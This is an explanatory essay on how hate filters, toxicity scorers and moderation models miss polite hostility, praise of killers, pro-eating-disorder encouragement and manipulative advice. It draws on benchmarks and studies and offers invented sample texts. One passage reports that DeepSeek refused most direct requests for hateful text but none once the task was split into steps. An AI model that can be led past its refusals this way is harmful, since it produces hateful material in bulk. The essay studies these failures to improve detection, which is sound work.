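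Soft hate speech is hostility towards a group that a writer conveys through reasonable-sounding argument, without slurs or threats. Serafis and Assimakopoulos (2024), in *Zooming in on the study of soft hate speech*, use the term for all indirect hate speech that falls below the legal threshold. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, use it more narrowly. They count irony, euphemism and coded insults as hard hate speech, along with slurs and threats, and reserve "soft" for hostile conclusions that readers reach by reasoning.

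Unlike the neighbour's remark about matches, the solicitor's letter contains nothing out of place that would prompt readers to search for a hidden point. Readers fill in the missing step so easily that they may think the conclusion was their own. If anyone objects, the solicitor can reply that he only reported the figures. *When AI goes full Nazi*, by OHPI, an Australian institute that works against online hate, describes a version of this defence called "noticing", in which bigots claim to be pointing out a fact about a group without judging it.

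### The missing half of the argument

Su and colleagues analyse such arguments with the Argumentum Model of Topics, a theory of everyday reasoning. Here is their own example, with "Group X" as the placeholder:

| Part of the argument | In the text? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared value | Yes | Groups that increase crime harm the community. |
| Claim about the group | Yes | Group X increase crime in our town. |
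| Premise | No | Group X harm our community. |
| Linking rule | No | If something causes harm, it should be controlled. |
| Conclusion | No | Group X should be expelled. |

The value and the claim together form the premise, and the linking rule connects the premise to the conclusion. Each rule belongs to a general pattern of reasoning, such as cause and effect, analogy or appeal to authority. In this theory, such reasoning is defeasible, meaning that it is generally plausible but new information can overturn it.

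The argument is weak when written out in full. The rule that harm should be controlled supports extra policing at least as well as expulsion. The claim also doesn't distinguish between some members and all of them. If 40 of the town's 2,000 Group X residents commit burglaries, crime rises, but expulsion would also punish the 1,960 who committed none. As with a hint, an opponent has to state the hidden steps before attacking them.

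Discourse analysts do similar work by hand. Serafis and Wildfeuer (2025), in *Studying soft hate speech online*, reconstruct the reasoning in news items that combine words and pictures. Text corpora omit the pictures, so a filter receives only part of the argument when a headline relies on its photograph to identify the group it presents as a threat.

### What SoftHateBench measured

To build their test set, Su and colleagues worked backwards from hostile conclusions. They gathered 265,959 items from six existing datasets, including Latent Hatred, and cut them down to 16,426 hateful posts. DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese language model, extracted each post's conclusion and target group. It then proposed premises that would support the conclusion and split each premise into a shared value and a claim about the group. To choose between candidates, the program scored each step of the argument:

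r = log((Effect + ε) / (Cost + ε))

Effect is high when another model rates the step as following from the previous one and not contradicting it. Cost is an estimate of the reader's effort and rises when the wording is hard to predict. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The formula comes from relevance theory, which holds that people favour interpretations from which they learn a lot with little effort.

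Trained annotators checked a selection of the results, which left 4,745 polite arguments about 28 groups. DeepSeek also wrote two more veiled versions of each, one replacing the group's name with a vaguer phrase and the other turning the argument into a casual post with disclaimers and hints. Someone could easily use this method to produce such material in bulk. DeepSeek refused 89 per cent of direct requests to write hateful content, but none when the researchers broke the task into these steps.

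The researchers then tested 12 detectors. These are the percentages of items that they flagged as hateful:

| Detector | Overt hate | Polite argument | Group name veiled | Casual post with disclaimers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |
| Average of 3 BERT-type hate classifiers | 57.3 | 16.8 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | 71.2 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 57.9 | 27.7 | 70.8 | 42.1 |
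| Gemma3-4B | 97.4 | 73.5 | 56.8 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |

LlamaGuard and Qwen3Guard are small models built for moderation. Qwen3Guard flagged far more items when the group's name was removed, which suggests it wasn't following the argument. The instructions don't explain the general-purpose models' misses, since the prompt listed "advocacy of exclusion, removal of rights, or harm" as hateful. GPT-OSS-20B often reasons step by step before it answers, but it still flagged only 10.7 per cent of the casual posts.

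### How much of the fall is real

The way the researchers chose their items exaggerates the fall. They kept an overt post only if more than seven of 11 detectors flagged it, and about half of the 12 detectors in the final test were among those 11. The polite versions had to get past two other hate classifiers. This made the overt set fairly easy to detect and the polite set fairly hard, particularly for the older classifiers.

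Some of the veiled items may also not be hostile. Three annotators examined 500 items of each kind and could infer a hostile conclusion from 85 per cent of the polite arguments, 76 per cent of those with a veiled name and 64 per cent of the casual posts. If only that 64 per cent of casual posts counts as hostile, GPT-5-mini, which flagged 49.8 per cent of the casual posts, could have a recall of up to 78 per cent. The average detector would still reach only about 33 per cent.

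A polite rewrite can lose the hostility of the original, as one published example shows. The original comment threatens to set fire to a woman's headscarf. The polite version states that public institutions often ban clothing that seems to promote a religious ideology, and that schools and governments in secular states have rejected Muslim headscarves. Nobody could infer the threat from this version, and a newspaper or a campaigner against the bans could print both of its sentences.

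The main test also counts only hits, so it gives no false-alarm rate. A smaller test adds harmless arguments, which the researchers made by reversing hostile conclusions to favour welcoming or protecting the group. GPT-5-mini classified 72.6 per cent of the mixed set correctly, DeepSeek 62.3 per cent and GPT-OSS 55.1 per cent. If the set was half harmless arguments and half casual posts with disclaimers, as these figures suggest, GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of the harmless arguments and the other two almost none. But a plea to welcome refugees is fairly easy to distinguish from an argument for expelling them. The test includes no letters asking for tighter border checks or more police, for which false alarms would matter most.

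Su and colleagues also tried giving models the hidden steps. On the casual posts, the small model Qwen3-4B rose from 23.0 to 92.4 per cent when the prompt included the premise, and to 94.2 per cent when it also included the linking rule. They conclude that models can recognise hostility but fail to reconstruct the reasoning behind it. That may be right, but a premise such as "Group X harm our community" gives the answer away. A fairer test would have the model work out the premise itself, for harmless texts as well as hostile ones. Otherwise the model might learn to label everything hostile, like the models in Arai and Ren's test that classed an offer to carry someone's shopping as contemptuous.

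### Politeness in real posts

The text in SoftHateBench is generated but resembles real posts. Annotators asked to tell 155 of its items from 155 real posts were right 57 per cent of the time, not much better than guessing.

Research on fear speech provides evidence from human-written messages. *Bridging the Narrative Divide* (2025) defines fear speech as language that presents a group as a threat, often through "reasoned or cautionary discourse". *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (2021) examined Indian WhatsApp groups and found that Perspective API scored fear speech as less toxic than hate speech, with scores close to those of messages without fear speech. An Indian list of hateful terms and an existing hate speech model also detected it poorly. In *Fear and Loathing on the Frontline* (2024), the toxicity scorer Detoxify gave hate speech an average of 0.65 and fear speech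 0.46, just below the usual cut-off of 0.5 for flagging a message.

Committed extremists can be polite as well. Hemphill, in *Very Fine People*, compared about 275,000 posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront and 756,000 from "alt-right" Twitter accounts with 510,000 ordinary Reddit comments. The extremists used less profanity than the Reddit users. They wrote in much the same way on their own forum as on Twitter, so they were probably not avoiding profanity only to get past moderators.

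Hemphill did find that the extremists often put "white" in front of words such as "power" and referred to groups with plural nouns such as "Jews" and "whites". Conservative politicians' most distinctive words were more mundane, so these markers don't simply identify right-wing speech. They would still be risky in a corpus filter, because historians of antisemitism use the same nouns.

### The look of scholarship

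*Mankind Quarterly* has looked like an anthropology journal since 1960, but it is a pseudoscientific publication that promotes white supremacy. Its longtime editor Richard Lynn was a professor of psychology who described himself as a "scientific racist". OpenPsych, a group of online journals started in 2014, advertises open peer review, though critics dispute its reviewers' qualifications and neutrality. The Institute for Historical Review in California published a journal of Holocaust denial from 1980 to 2002. It calls its work "historical revisionism", a term that historians also use for ordinary reinterpretation of the past.

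Holocaust denial often has the same structure as soft hate speech, although it is not obviously an endorsement of harm because it contains no praise for killing. A writer might start from the shared value that historians should test every figure, then claim that the number of Jewish dead is exaggerated. Readers infer who must have exaggerated it and why. In doing so, the writer accuses the victims of fraud and excuses the killers.

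An invented abstract shows what the style can do for the Mill Road fire:

> Several studies report that social cohesion improves after the removal of temporary accommodation, whatever the means of removal. The effect appears strongest where removal is rapid. Further research should establish whether it persists.

The unnamed studies make the article sound authoritative, and the word "appears" makes the writer sound careful. Only the phrase "whatever the means of removal" shows that the article treats burning a hostel with people inside as one option among several. Public health papers use similar phrases for innocent reasons.

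Exposing this kind of writing can take specialists years. When the British writer David Irving sued the historian Deborah Lipstadt for calling him a Holocaust denier, the historian Richard Evans and his assistants spent about two years comparing Irving's claims with the original documents for the defence. They found that he had repeatedly misrepresented the documents, and Irving lost the case in 2000. A corpus filter processes only the text of a page and doesn't check the sources cited in its footnotes.

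It takes less work to train a detector on texts labelled by where they were published. *A Weakly Supervised Classifier and Dataset of White Supremacist Language* (2023) uses posts from sites such as Stormfront, Iron March and 4chan, so that a detector can also recognise the ideology in text without direct hate speech, such as glorification of Nazism. However, a detector trained on forum posts may not recognise the same ideas in a journal article. Developers could block the journals' web addresses, but that would miss copies and summaries on other sites. They don't always block even notorious sites. C4, a corpus filtered with a list of bad words, contained text from Stormfront, which ranked 27,505th among its sites, according to Gizmodo.

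Reference works can also pass such material on. Public Citizen's *xAI and Grok's Antisemitic, White Nationalist Rhetoric Should Immediately Disqualify Them* cites a Cornell analysis of Grokipedia, an AI-generated online encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. The analysis counted 42 citations of Stormfront and 107 of VDare, a white nationalist site. Poulson, in *[Editorial] In defense of critical citations*, replies that many of the Stormfront citations document the movement without approving of it. In one article, for example, five of the seven concern rivalries between white nationalist groups and their reactions to a leader's conviction for child pornography. Settling the dispute requires reading how each article uses its source, not just counting citations.

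### Quality classifiers and educated prose

Many developers run a quality classifier as well as a harm filter. The classifier keeps web pages that resemble chosen examples of good writing and does not specifically look for harm. Polite hostility might score above average on it.

An early example is the quality filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the filter, a classifier that used word statistics to tell Wikipedia, books and a web-page collection called OpenWebText apart from random Common Crawl pages, and used it to score articles from American school newspapers. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), the filter gave higher scores to schools in wealthier, more educated and urban areas. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, adds that the filter's measure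 of quality did not match truthfulness or winning a Pulitzer prize.

Newer classifiers learn from a language model's ratings. For FineWeb-Edu, a popular web corpus, developers had Llama 3 rate pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The prompt, which *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) prints in full, gives points for relevance to school subjects, coherence and clear writing, but not for factual accuracy.

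Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, provide the most direct evidence that style affects these scores. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. They then scored both versions with three quality classifiers:

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rise |
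|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 |

At the usual cut-off of 3, the classifier rejected the original but accepted the version in the new style for between 5 and 7 per cent of the documents. When the researchers repeated the test with FineWeb-Edu on 26 subject areas, the average score rose in every one.

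Part of the error comes from the language model whose ratings the classifiers copy. Human annotators scored 100 documents an average of 0.77 points lower than the model did. The researchers picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the typical gap is probably smaller. Some of the extra points may also be deserved, because rewriting can improve a page by removing clutter and organizing its contents.

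A search found no study that ran hostile essays through a quality classifier, so it is only an inference that a polite style helps them score well. Dense academic prose might score poorly, since FineWeb-Edu's prompt favours material for schoolchildren and penalises complexity. A plain, encyclopedia-style page on "differences between populations" seems more likely to score well than a paper full of statistics. Researchers could check by running a classifier over essay-length versions of SoftHateBench's overt and polite arguments.

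A polite essay may not even need a high quality score to be kept. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that quality classifiers work mainly by discarding poor text, and that what they keep doesn't closely resemble the good examples. If so, well-organised prose has a good chance of getting through. Some developers also combine classifiers to keep more text. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) describes two classifiers whose lists of the top 1,000 web domains had only 368 in common. If a page has to pass only one of them, a polished essay rejected by the first may still be kept by the second.

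One possible remedy is to ask about accuracy as well. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a suite of French and English models, used a rating prompt that covers accuracy, depth, grammar and general usefulness. But language models may judge accuracy partly by appearance. In *GenAI vs. Human Fact-Checkers* (2025), the models' reasons for rating content as credible included references, detail, balance and formal language. GPT-4o often treated direct quotations from public figures as a sign of credibility, even though politicians can spread misinformation. Articles in *Mankind Quarterly* could therefore get higher accuracy scores because they have footnotes.

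Quality filters can also remove the replies. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that these filters often exclude whole communities, topics and minority dialects. A corpus might therefore keep the solicitor's letter but lose a hostel resident's account of the same years if she wrote it in hesitant English.

### Telling soft hate from legitimate argument

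Polite hostility is worth trying to detect because it can reach people whom slurs would repel, and over time it may make discrimination seem like common sense. Filtering only crude language also treats people unequally, because it removes a commenter's post for swearing but leaves up a solicitor's polite argument for the same thing.

But we don't know that he wants the same thing. Another reader might conclude from his letter that Mill Road needs a police patrol, or that the hostel needs better locks because the burglars were robbing its residents. SoftHateBench avoids this problem because each argument was generated from a known hostile conclusion. A web page has only the two sentences, so if a filter assumes the worst conclusion, its judgement rests partly on a guess.

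Su and colleagues found that detectors did worst on politics and social class, where hostility resembles ordinary debate. GPT-5-mini flagged 73 per cent of the overt hate against "elites" but only 20 per cent of the polite arguments, and DeepSeek flagged none of the latter. The researchers suggest that the cause may be uneven safety training or uncertainty about what should count as hate. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since a polite argument that rich people have too much power is normal politics. Judging by the scores, the group probably had only about 30 items.

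Scientific claims about groups need similar care. Doctors must be able to report that a disease is more common in one population than another. Honest researchers also sometimes publish results about groups that turn out to be wrong, so an error is not evidence of hostility. Pseudo-scholars are easier to recognise by how they treat contrary evidence across many publications, and a single page rarely shows this.

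With a longer text, labellers could still ask whether the writer would apply the same rule to other people. If burglaries had risen after a pub opened, for example, the solicitor would presumably not want every drinker out of the village. Labellers could also ask whether the argument moves from some members of a group to all of them, or ignores other likely causes. Two sentences in a newsletter will often be too little to answer these questions.

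A better benchmark would pair each hostile argument with one that uses the same value and claim but states a moderate conclusion, such as a request for street lighting. It would report recall and false alarms together. Without that comparison, a developer who tightened a filter until it caught the solicitor's letter couldn't tell how many ordinary complaints about crime it was also deleting.

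## Praise of violence and self-harm in online communities

Members of some online communities already agree that a harmful act is good, and they speak of it with affection. They call a killer brave, or tell someone who is starving herself that they are proud of her. A scorer trained on insults and threats may miss this praise because the same words appear mostly in harmless text in its training data.

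Violent extremists admire people who hurt others, while members of pro-eating-disorder and pro-suicide communities encourage one another to harm themselves. Many of these members are ill or in distress, and some of the comfort they give each other is real, so their language needs separate treatment.

### Attackers as saints

The Nazis made martyrs of a saboteur whom the French executed in 1923 and an activist whom communists reportedly killed in 1930. *The Lineage of Violence* (Lewis et al., 2023) describes a newer version of this practice, in which far-right users of a messaging app call both living and dead mass killers saints. This newer practice grew quickly after a shooting in New Zealand in March 2019, when supporters drew the gunman in the style of a religious painting. By 2020 they were circulating a list of 50 saints. From 2021 they published monthly calendars of attacks, arrests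 and birthdays, and a film released in 2022 celebrated 105 killers.

Jihadist groups have long honoured their dead in magazines, blogs and social media posts, and *Visual representations of martyrdom* compares their images with those of the far right. A text corpus leaves out the images but may still include the wording of the fact sheets that Lewis and colleagues describe, which look like trading cards and give an attack's details, death toll and a list of further reading. Without the pictures, such a card could read like an encyclopaedia entry. The praise comes mostly from where and when people post the card, on a channel devoted to saints and on the anniversary of the attack.

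Admirers also credit attackers with good motives. Macklin, in *Saints Culture*, explains that calling attackers saints recasts racist atrocities as quasi-religious acts in "defense" of race and nation. On the village forum, an admirer of the Mill Road arsonist might write that he did what any father should, that he stood guard while the council slept, or that the street is clean again. These remarks present the fire as a duty, a defence and a cleansing without mentioning it.

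They also don't call for action. But public honour is a reward, and readers can infer that the next attacker would receive it too. According to Lewis and colleagues, the calendars are meant to inspire new attackers, with earlier death tolls as scores to beat. A gunman who attacked an American supermarket in 2022 had copied 67 per cent of his manifesto from the New Zealand gunman's. Another attacker that year thanked the network that published this material, which quickly declared him a saint. These cases show that some killers admired earlier ones, but they don't isolate the effect of praise, because the same network also spread ideology and practical guides.

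### Separating praise from reports and calls to action

A moderation policy can put praise in its own category. *BingoGuard* (2025), which presents moderation models that rate severity, puts praise and glorification at the top of its scale for violent crime. It places references to terrorist attacks and genocides "without endorsement or glorification" one level down, alongside instructions for hurting specific people. A cut-off at that lower level would remove these references along with the instructions and the praise.

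A German competition in 2026 tested whether detectors could distinguish between attitudes to violence. Its organisers supplied tweets from a right-wing extremist network and labelled each as showing the author's own readiness for violence, a call to violence, support, glorification, some other link to violence, or none. In *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026*, Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026) describe the winning system, in which nine fine-tuned language models vote on each tweet. They note that the violence categories differ more in a tweet's function than in its wording.

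Their system achieved a macro-F1 of 54.8 on violence, compared with 89.6 on a separate task of spotting calls to action of any kind. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because each task has one very common category that is easy to get right, and it counts for a sixth of the violence score but half of the other. If the system was almost perfect on tweets with no link to violence, its average F1 on the other five violence categories was about 46.

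The dataset provides little evidence about praise in particular. Only 27 of some 16,400 training tweets were labelled as glorification, so the researchers had GPT-5.4 write 81 more. If glorification were equally rare in the test set, there would be about seven such tweets, and a single one would noticeably change the category's score.

Reports about extremists cause the opposite mistake. In *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026), an expert closely read 30 documents from the Dolma corpus that two language models had both judged extremist. Four were news articles. Another was written to make extreme ideas seem normal, and the researchers note that people often write such texts to avoid breaking any rules.

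### Illness as discipline, encouragement as support

Pro-eating-disorder communities typically present restricting food as a lifestyle or a sign of self-discipline, according to Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues (2026), in *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos*. Once members see an illness as an achievement, they can encourage it in the language of any support group. Take an invented reply:

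> So proud of you for staying strong today. Don't let them talk you out of it.

The same reply can be kind to someone who has posted about stopping drinking but encourage someone who is hiding an eating disorder from her family to stay ill. A filter that scores the reply without the post above it cannot tell these cases apart.

Lerman, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?*, studied this kind of exchange in 2.6 million tweets about dieting, body image and eating disorders, posted by 557,000 users between October 2022 and March 2023, along with samples from Reddit and TikTok. They grouped the Twitter users by who retweeted whom and had GPT-4 summarise 200 posts from each group. Several of the ten largest groups promoted anorexia, while another mainly criticised those groups.

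The researchers then ran an emotion classifier over the posts and the replies. In the pro-anorexia groups, original posts expressed more sadness, fear and disgust than posts elsewhere, and replies expressed more joy and love. Mental health forums on Reddit and the group that criticised anorexia showed the same pattern. Both helpful and harmful communities therefore tend to respond to sad posts with warm replies.

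Toxicity scores were misleading too. Posts in eating disorder and mental health communities generally scored higher than the replies, probably because people described their own suffering bluntly. The scorer also often flagged critics of anorexia, who swore at the people promoting it. A toxicity filter would tend to delete accounts of suffering and criticism of anorexia but keep the encouragement. Lerman and colleagues say they measured toxicity because harmful content was too ambiguous and dependent on context to identify directly. They did not label individual posts as promoting anorexia, so their study can't be used to measure a detector's recall.

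Pro-suicide websites more often argue from principle. *Internet Pathways in Suicidality*, a research review, says their main argument is that individuals have a right to end their lives. Campaigners for assisted dying use similar words in a legitimate political debate. The review also describes interviews with ten regular visitors to self-injury and suicide forums, who said they found empathy and fellowship there. Their accounts can't represent all such forums, but they help explain why members might see a site as supportive when outsiders see it as dangerous.

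### What happened when Instagram restricted tags

In 2012 Instagram blocked searches for some tags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. *Thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) examined 2.5 million pro-eating-disorder posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users responded by altering the spelling of the restricted tags. The new spellings grew more elaborate over time, and participation and support were 15 to 30 per cent higher in the communities that used the altered tags. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) adds that posts with these tags referred to self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the wider community did.

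The further claim in Georgia Tech's headline, that banning words makes things worse, is stronger than the evidence. The researchers observed what happened on one platform and had no comparable community without restrictions. Casual users may have left, in which case the most committed members would account for more of the remaining posts even if nobody's views had changed. The researchers suggested leaving the tags searchable and showing anyone who selected one links to organisations that offer help.

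*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up study of more than two million Instagram posts, found that altered spellings became more frequent and moved further from the originals. Newcomers drove the change, and those who adopted the more extreme spellings tended to stay longer. The spellings had probably become a sign of belonging as well as a way around the restrictions.

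An altered spelling is poor evidence that a page promotes an eating disorder. Lerman and colleagues found misspelled recovery tags on TikTok that led to videos about getting better.

### What recent moderation tests measure

Tests on suicide-related text mostly assess how much danger the writer is in. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) had a psychiatrist rate 516 posts from a Reddit forum on four levels, from general signs of distress to a suicide attempt. Commercial moderation tools separated the high-risk posts from the others well (F1 of 0.86) but did badly at assigning the four levels (macro-F1 of 0.40), too often choosing the most severe. The tools could help find people who need urgent help, but a corpus developer who used their scores to remove harmful text would probably delete many pleas for help.

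Jokes and metaphors make detection less reliable. Chen, Carrotte and colleagues (2026), in *FigSIM*, ran three moderation models on 1,049 memes from a forum for suicide memes. These are the percentages that each model flagged for suicide or self-harm:

| What the meme expresses | Azure | Llama Guard | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the severity scale | 30 | 30 | 14 |
| A wish to be dead | 27 | 31 | 24 |
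| Suicidal thoughts | 62 | 39 | 48 |
| Suicide planning | 56 | 51 | 50 |
| A suicide attempt | 66 | 43 | 58 |

Azure and Llama Guard flagged memes that expressed nothing suicidal about as often as memes that expressed a wish to be dead. About 86 per cent of the memes used irony, metaphor or wordplay, and Azure tended to score these memes lower than plainly worded ones of the same severity.

Some of the memes were correctly left unflagged, since a person may share a dark joke to cope with a bad week. The dataset doesn't label whether a meme is harmful, and the psychiatrist's ratings don't show whether a post encourages anyone else. A test of endorsement would need replies like "so proud of you for staying strong", the posts they answer, and labels for what each reply encourages.

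Implicit endorsement of harm is even harder to detect in video. Shaveet and colleagues describe a clip that combines an empty bowl, the word "breakfast", a slow song about wanting a perfect body and a coded tag. Each part is harmless, but together they promote an eating disorder. *Distributed Implicit Harm* (2026) tested models on real clips of various kinds whose harm is spread over harmless parts in this way. No model detected more than 40 per cent of the harmful clips. GPT-5.4 detected 12.5 per cent with a basic prompt and 18.8 per cent when the prompt described the types of harm, while passing nearly all of the harmless clips. A web crawl would usually keep only the caption and comments, so a filter would have even less evidence of the harm.

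### A memorial, a recovery diary and a fan page

Three invented posts show how far the idea of implicit endorsement can separate these cases. The first is by the sister of a man who died by suicide:

> It's been a year today, Sam. You fought so hard for so long, and I hope you are at peace now. We love you and always will.

The second comes from a diary:

> Day 40. I stayed strong at dinner and didn't give in. So proud of myself.

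The third is about the man who burned down the Mill Road hostel:

> Tom turns thirty in prison today. He gave up his freedom so that our children could sleep safely. Please light a candle for him.

One test for endorsement is whether the affection would remain if the harmful act had never happened. Sam's sister would love him anyway, but Tom's admirers care about him because of the fire, and they describe his crime as a sacrifice for children. Tom's mother could wish him a happy birthday without endorsing what he did.

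*Guidance on Content Harmful to Children* (2025), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, makes a similar distinction for memorials. Ofcom accepts a post expressing the belief that someone who died by suicide is in a better place, but it counts content that portrays suicide as a positive way to end distress as harmful to children. Sam's sister's post is acceptable by this standard, although "at peace now" comes close to the limit. If she had added that he made the right choice, a reader could reasonably take the post as approval.

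The only justified label for the diary as it stands is "can't tell," because the writer may have resisted the illness and eaten, or resisted her family and not eaten. A next line saying that her mother had cried with happiness would probably show that she ate.

Even a diary that is clearly about recovery can cause harm. Ofcom warns that some include specific weights or calorie counts that a vulnerable child might copy, and it treats such detail as harmful to readers whatever the writer intended. The writer has not endorsed the illness, so a labeller should record the risky detail separately from the writer's stance.

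A word-statistics classifier has little evidence for telling these situations apart, since "love", "peace", "strong" and "proud" fit all of them. Training it on pro-eating-disorder and pro-suicide forums could make it less accurate. It would associate words about dinner, illness and death with harm, and might then flag Sam's memorial and every recovery diary but not Tom's birthday. A language model could do better, but only if it had information about what Tom did, which his admirers don't need to explain to each other.

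The site a post came from can help show whether the post endorses self-harm. In *When "Self-Harm" Means "Suicide"*, Lind, Razi and colleagues found no approval of self-harm in adolescents' posts on a purpose-built peer-support platform, and suggest that the platform's rules may be one reason. A diary from that platform is probably about recovery. The source is weaker evidence on more open sites because, as Ofcom notes, people also post harmful comments under genuine recovery posts. A single crawled page may contain both, so one label for the whole page would be wrong for part of it.

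Labelling such text also requires people who know the communities. Shaveet and colleagues propose pairing clinicians with people in recovery who still come across this material. The people in recovery would recognise current references, and the clinicians would judge whether the behaviour they refer to is part of an illness.

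## Manipulation and exploitation recommended in advice and business writing

Nearly every filter for harmful text counts violence and self-harm as harms, even if it often fails to recognise them. Far fewer filters count lying to customers, manipulating a partner, exploiting staff or dodging a duty to a tenant. Ordinary advice sometimes recommends all of these, usually under a more attractive name. A sales guide might present deceit as persuasion:

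> Persuasion means helping people past their doubts. Tell them the price goes up on Friday. You can always extend the offer on Monday.

A dating column might call manipulation confidence:

> Confident men don't chase. After a really good week together, go quiet for a few days and don't explain. She'll wonder what she did wrong, and she'll try harder.

A management memo might call exploitation efficiency:

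> Seasonal staff on sponsored visas rarely query their hours. Giving them the unpaid set-up shift first will improve efficiency across the site.

Unlike the neighbour on Mill Road, these writers give clear instructions rather than hints, but they leave out the harm. They don't mention that the price isn't really going up, that the man means to make the woman anxious, or that the staff work unpaid because they could lose their visas if they complained. A reader doesn't have to decode the wording, but does have to think about the person affected to see the harm.

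### Clean words and missing categories

A filter can miss this advice partly because of its vocabulary. The sales guide contains no insult, threat or slur, so a lexical scorer trained on abusive comments has nothing to detect.

The filter may also have no category for the harm. Blunter wording wouldn't help then, since even "Lie to your customers about the price" isn't toxic by Perspective's definition. Adding a category wouldn't be enough by itself, because a classifier that had learned to associate manipulation with words like "gaslighting" would still miss the dating column.

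Published definitions make the missing categories easy to check. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, compiled 174 categories from 17 safety taxonomies, though they were looking for a different gap, the lack of any category for a child who tells a chatbot about abuse. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* adds one attribute to their list, for sexually explicit text. Mendu and colleagues also trained HarmFormer, a small model for filtering web pages that classifies each page separately for five types of harm.

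| Filter | What it covers | Closest match to the three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | Toxicity, severe toxicity, insults, profanity, identity attacks, threats, sexually explicit text | None |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm | None |
| HarmFormer | Hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities, self-inflicted harm | Illegal activities, including guides to financial fraud |
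| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 13 categories of harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence | Advice on how to commit illicit acts |
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | 14 categories, including crimes, hate, privacy and defamation | Text that encourages or endorses non-violent crimes |

The categories for illegal acts cover some of this advice. Many countries ban false sales deadlines and unpaid shifts, so the guide and the memo could both count as encouraging an offence. The dating column's advice is legal almost everywhere, so these categories generally don't cover it.

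A filter would still have to recognise the offence, and the memo doesn't mention wage law. Models probably learn these categories mostly from more obvious crimes. Smuggling and hacking made up about 80 per cent of the harmful pages that Mendu and colleagues found in their illegal category. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* gives its model a score of 0.75 for illicit advice and 0.95 for sexual content, out of a maximum of 1. The score combines precision and recall across all thresholds, but it also depends on how common each category is in the test data, so the comparison is rough.

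A language model may label manipulative advice as harmful even when none of its categories clearly covers it. In one snippet that Mendu and colleagues took from a real web page, the writer advises readers to send a man a photograph of a faked positive pregnancy test, copy in his girlfriend, and then "sit back, relax". GPT-4o labelled it Toxic, although none of the five types of harm clearly includes lying to a former lover. This is a single published example of unusually blatant advice, so it is weak evidence of how GPT-4o would treat the dating column.

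### Filters that do name manipulation

The gap has persisted partly because developers borrow categories from one another. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 34,248 prompts and exchanges with chatbots for training moderation models. They chose their 12 core categories from those that overlapped with the taxonomies of OpenAI, Perspective, Llama Guard and one other source, and none of the 12 covers manipulation or deceit.

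However, annotators could also choose "Other" and describe the problem in their own words. The researchers sorted these descriptions into nine more categories, including "Manipulation", "Fraud/Deception" and "Immoral/Unethical", so annotators evidently noticed these harms when they had a way to record them.

It is less clear that naming the extra categories makes a filter more accurate. On general safety tests, a model averaged an F1 of 0.803 when its prompt listed them and 0.787 with only the core list. After the researchers added training examples of a chatbot refusing harmful requests, the core list did slightly better, at 0.813 against 0.808. The effect on manipulation could be larger than these averages show, because the tests covered harmful text in general.

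Some newer moderation models have a suitable category. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists "Unethical Acts", which includes behaviour that is legal but still considered unethical. Read literally, this covers all three examples. But the category's own examples are mostly hate, insults, threats and misinformation, and do not include manipulation or exploitation. The developers also wrote some training prompts around keywords for each category, such as "bomb" and "TNT" for explosives. It is hard to think of a keyword that would produce advice to go quiet for a few days. A policy can therefore include a harm that the model has rarely seen in training.

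*SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to describing the dating column. Its taxonomy has a category for psychological manipulation and emotional abuse, which includes teaching manipulation methods, glorifying cases of manipulation and supplying scripts. It has no category for exploiting workers, though it covers sexual exploitation and economic crimes. Under the default instructions, the model must judge content only against the listed categories and mark everything else as safe, so it would be following its instructions if it passed a memo about a legal but ruthless shift pattern.

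Developers can replace SingGuard's policy each time they use the model, so they could add a rule about workers. According to *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), most leading moderation models instead depend on a fixed set of categories from their training. In tests with changed policies, covering rules of all kinds, SingGuard's accuracy was 74 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model. Bai and colleagues also found that SingGuard is more reliable when it checks one rule at a time. This takes more computing time as the policy grows, although they describe a way to run the checks in parallel.

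Most of these definitions were written for chatbot conversations, so a developer would need to adapt them for web pages. Llama Guard's wording would adapt well, since it already covers text that endorses a crime as well as text that helps someone commit one. KORA, a benchmark for chatbots that children use, extends the same idea beyond crime with a category for content that makes "interpersonal cruelty or unethical social conduct" seem acceptable.

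### Datasets of people being manipulated

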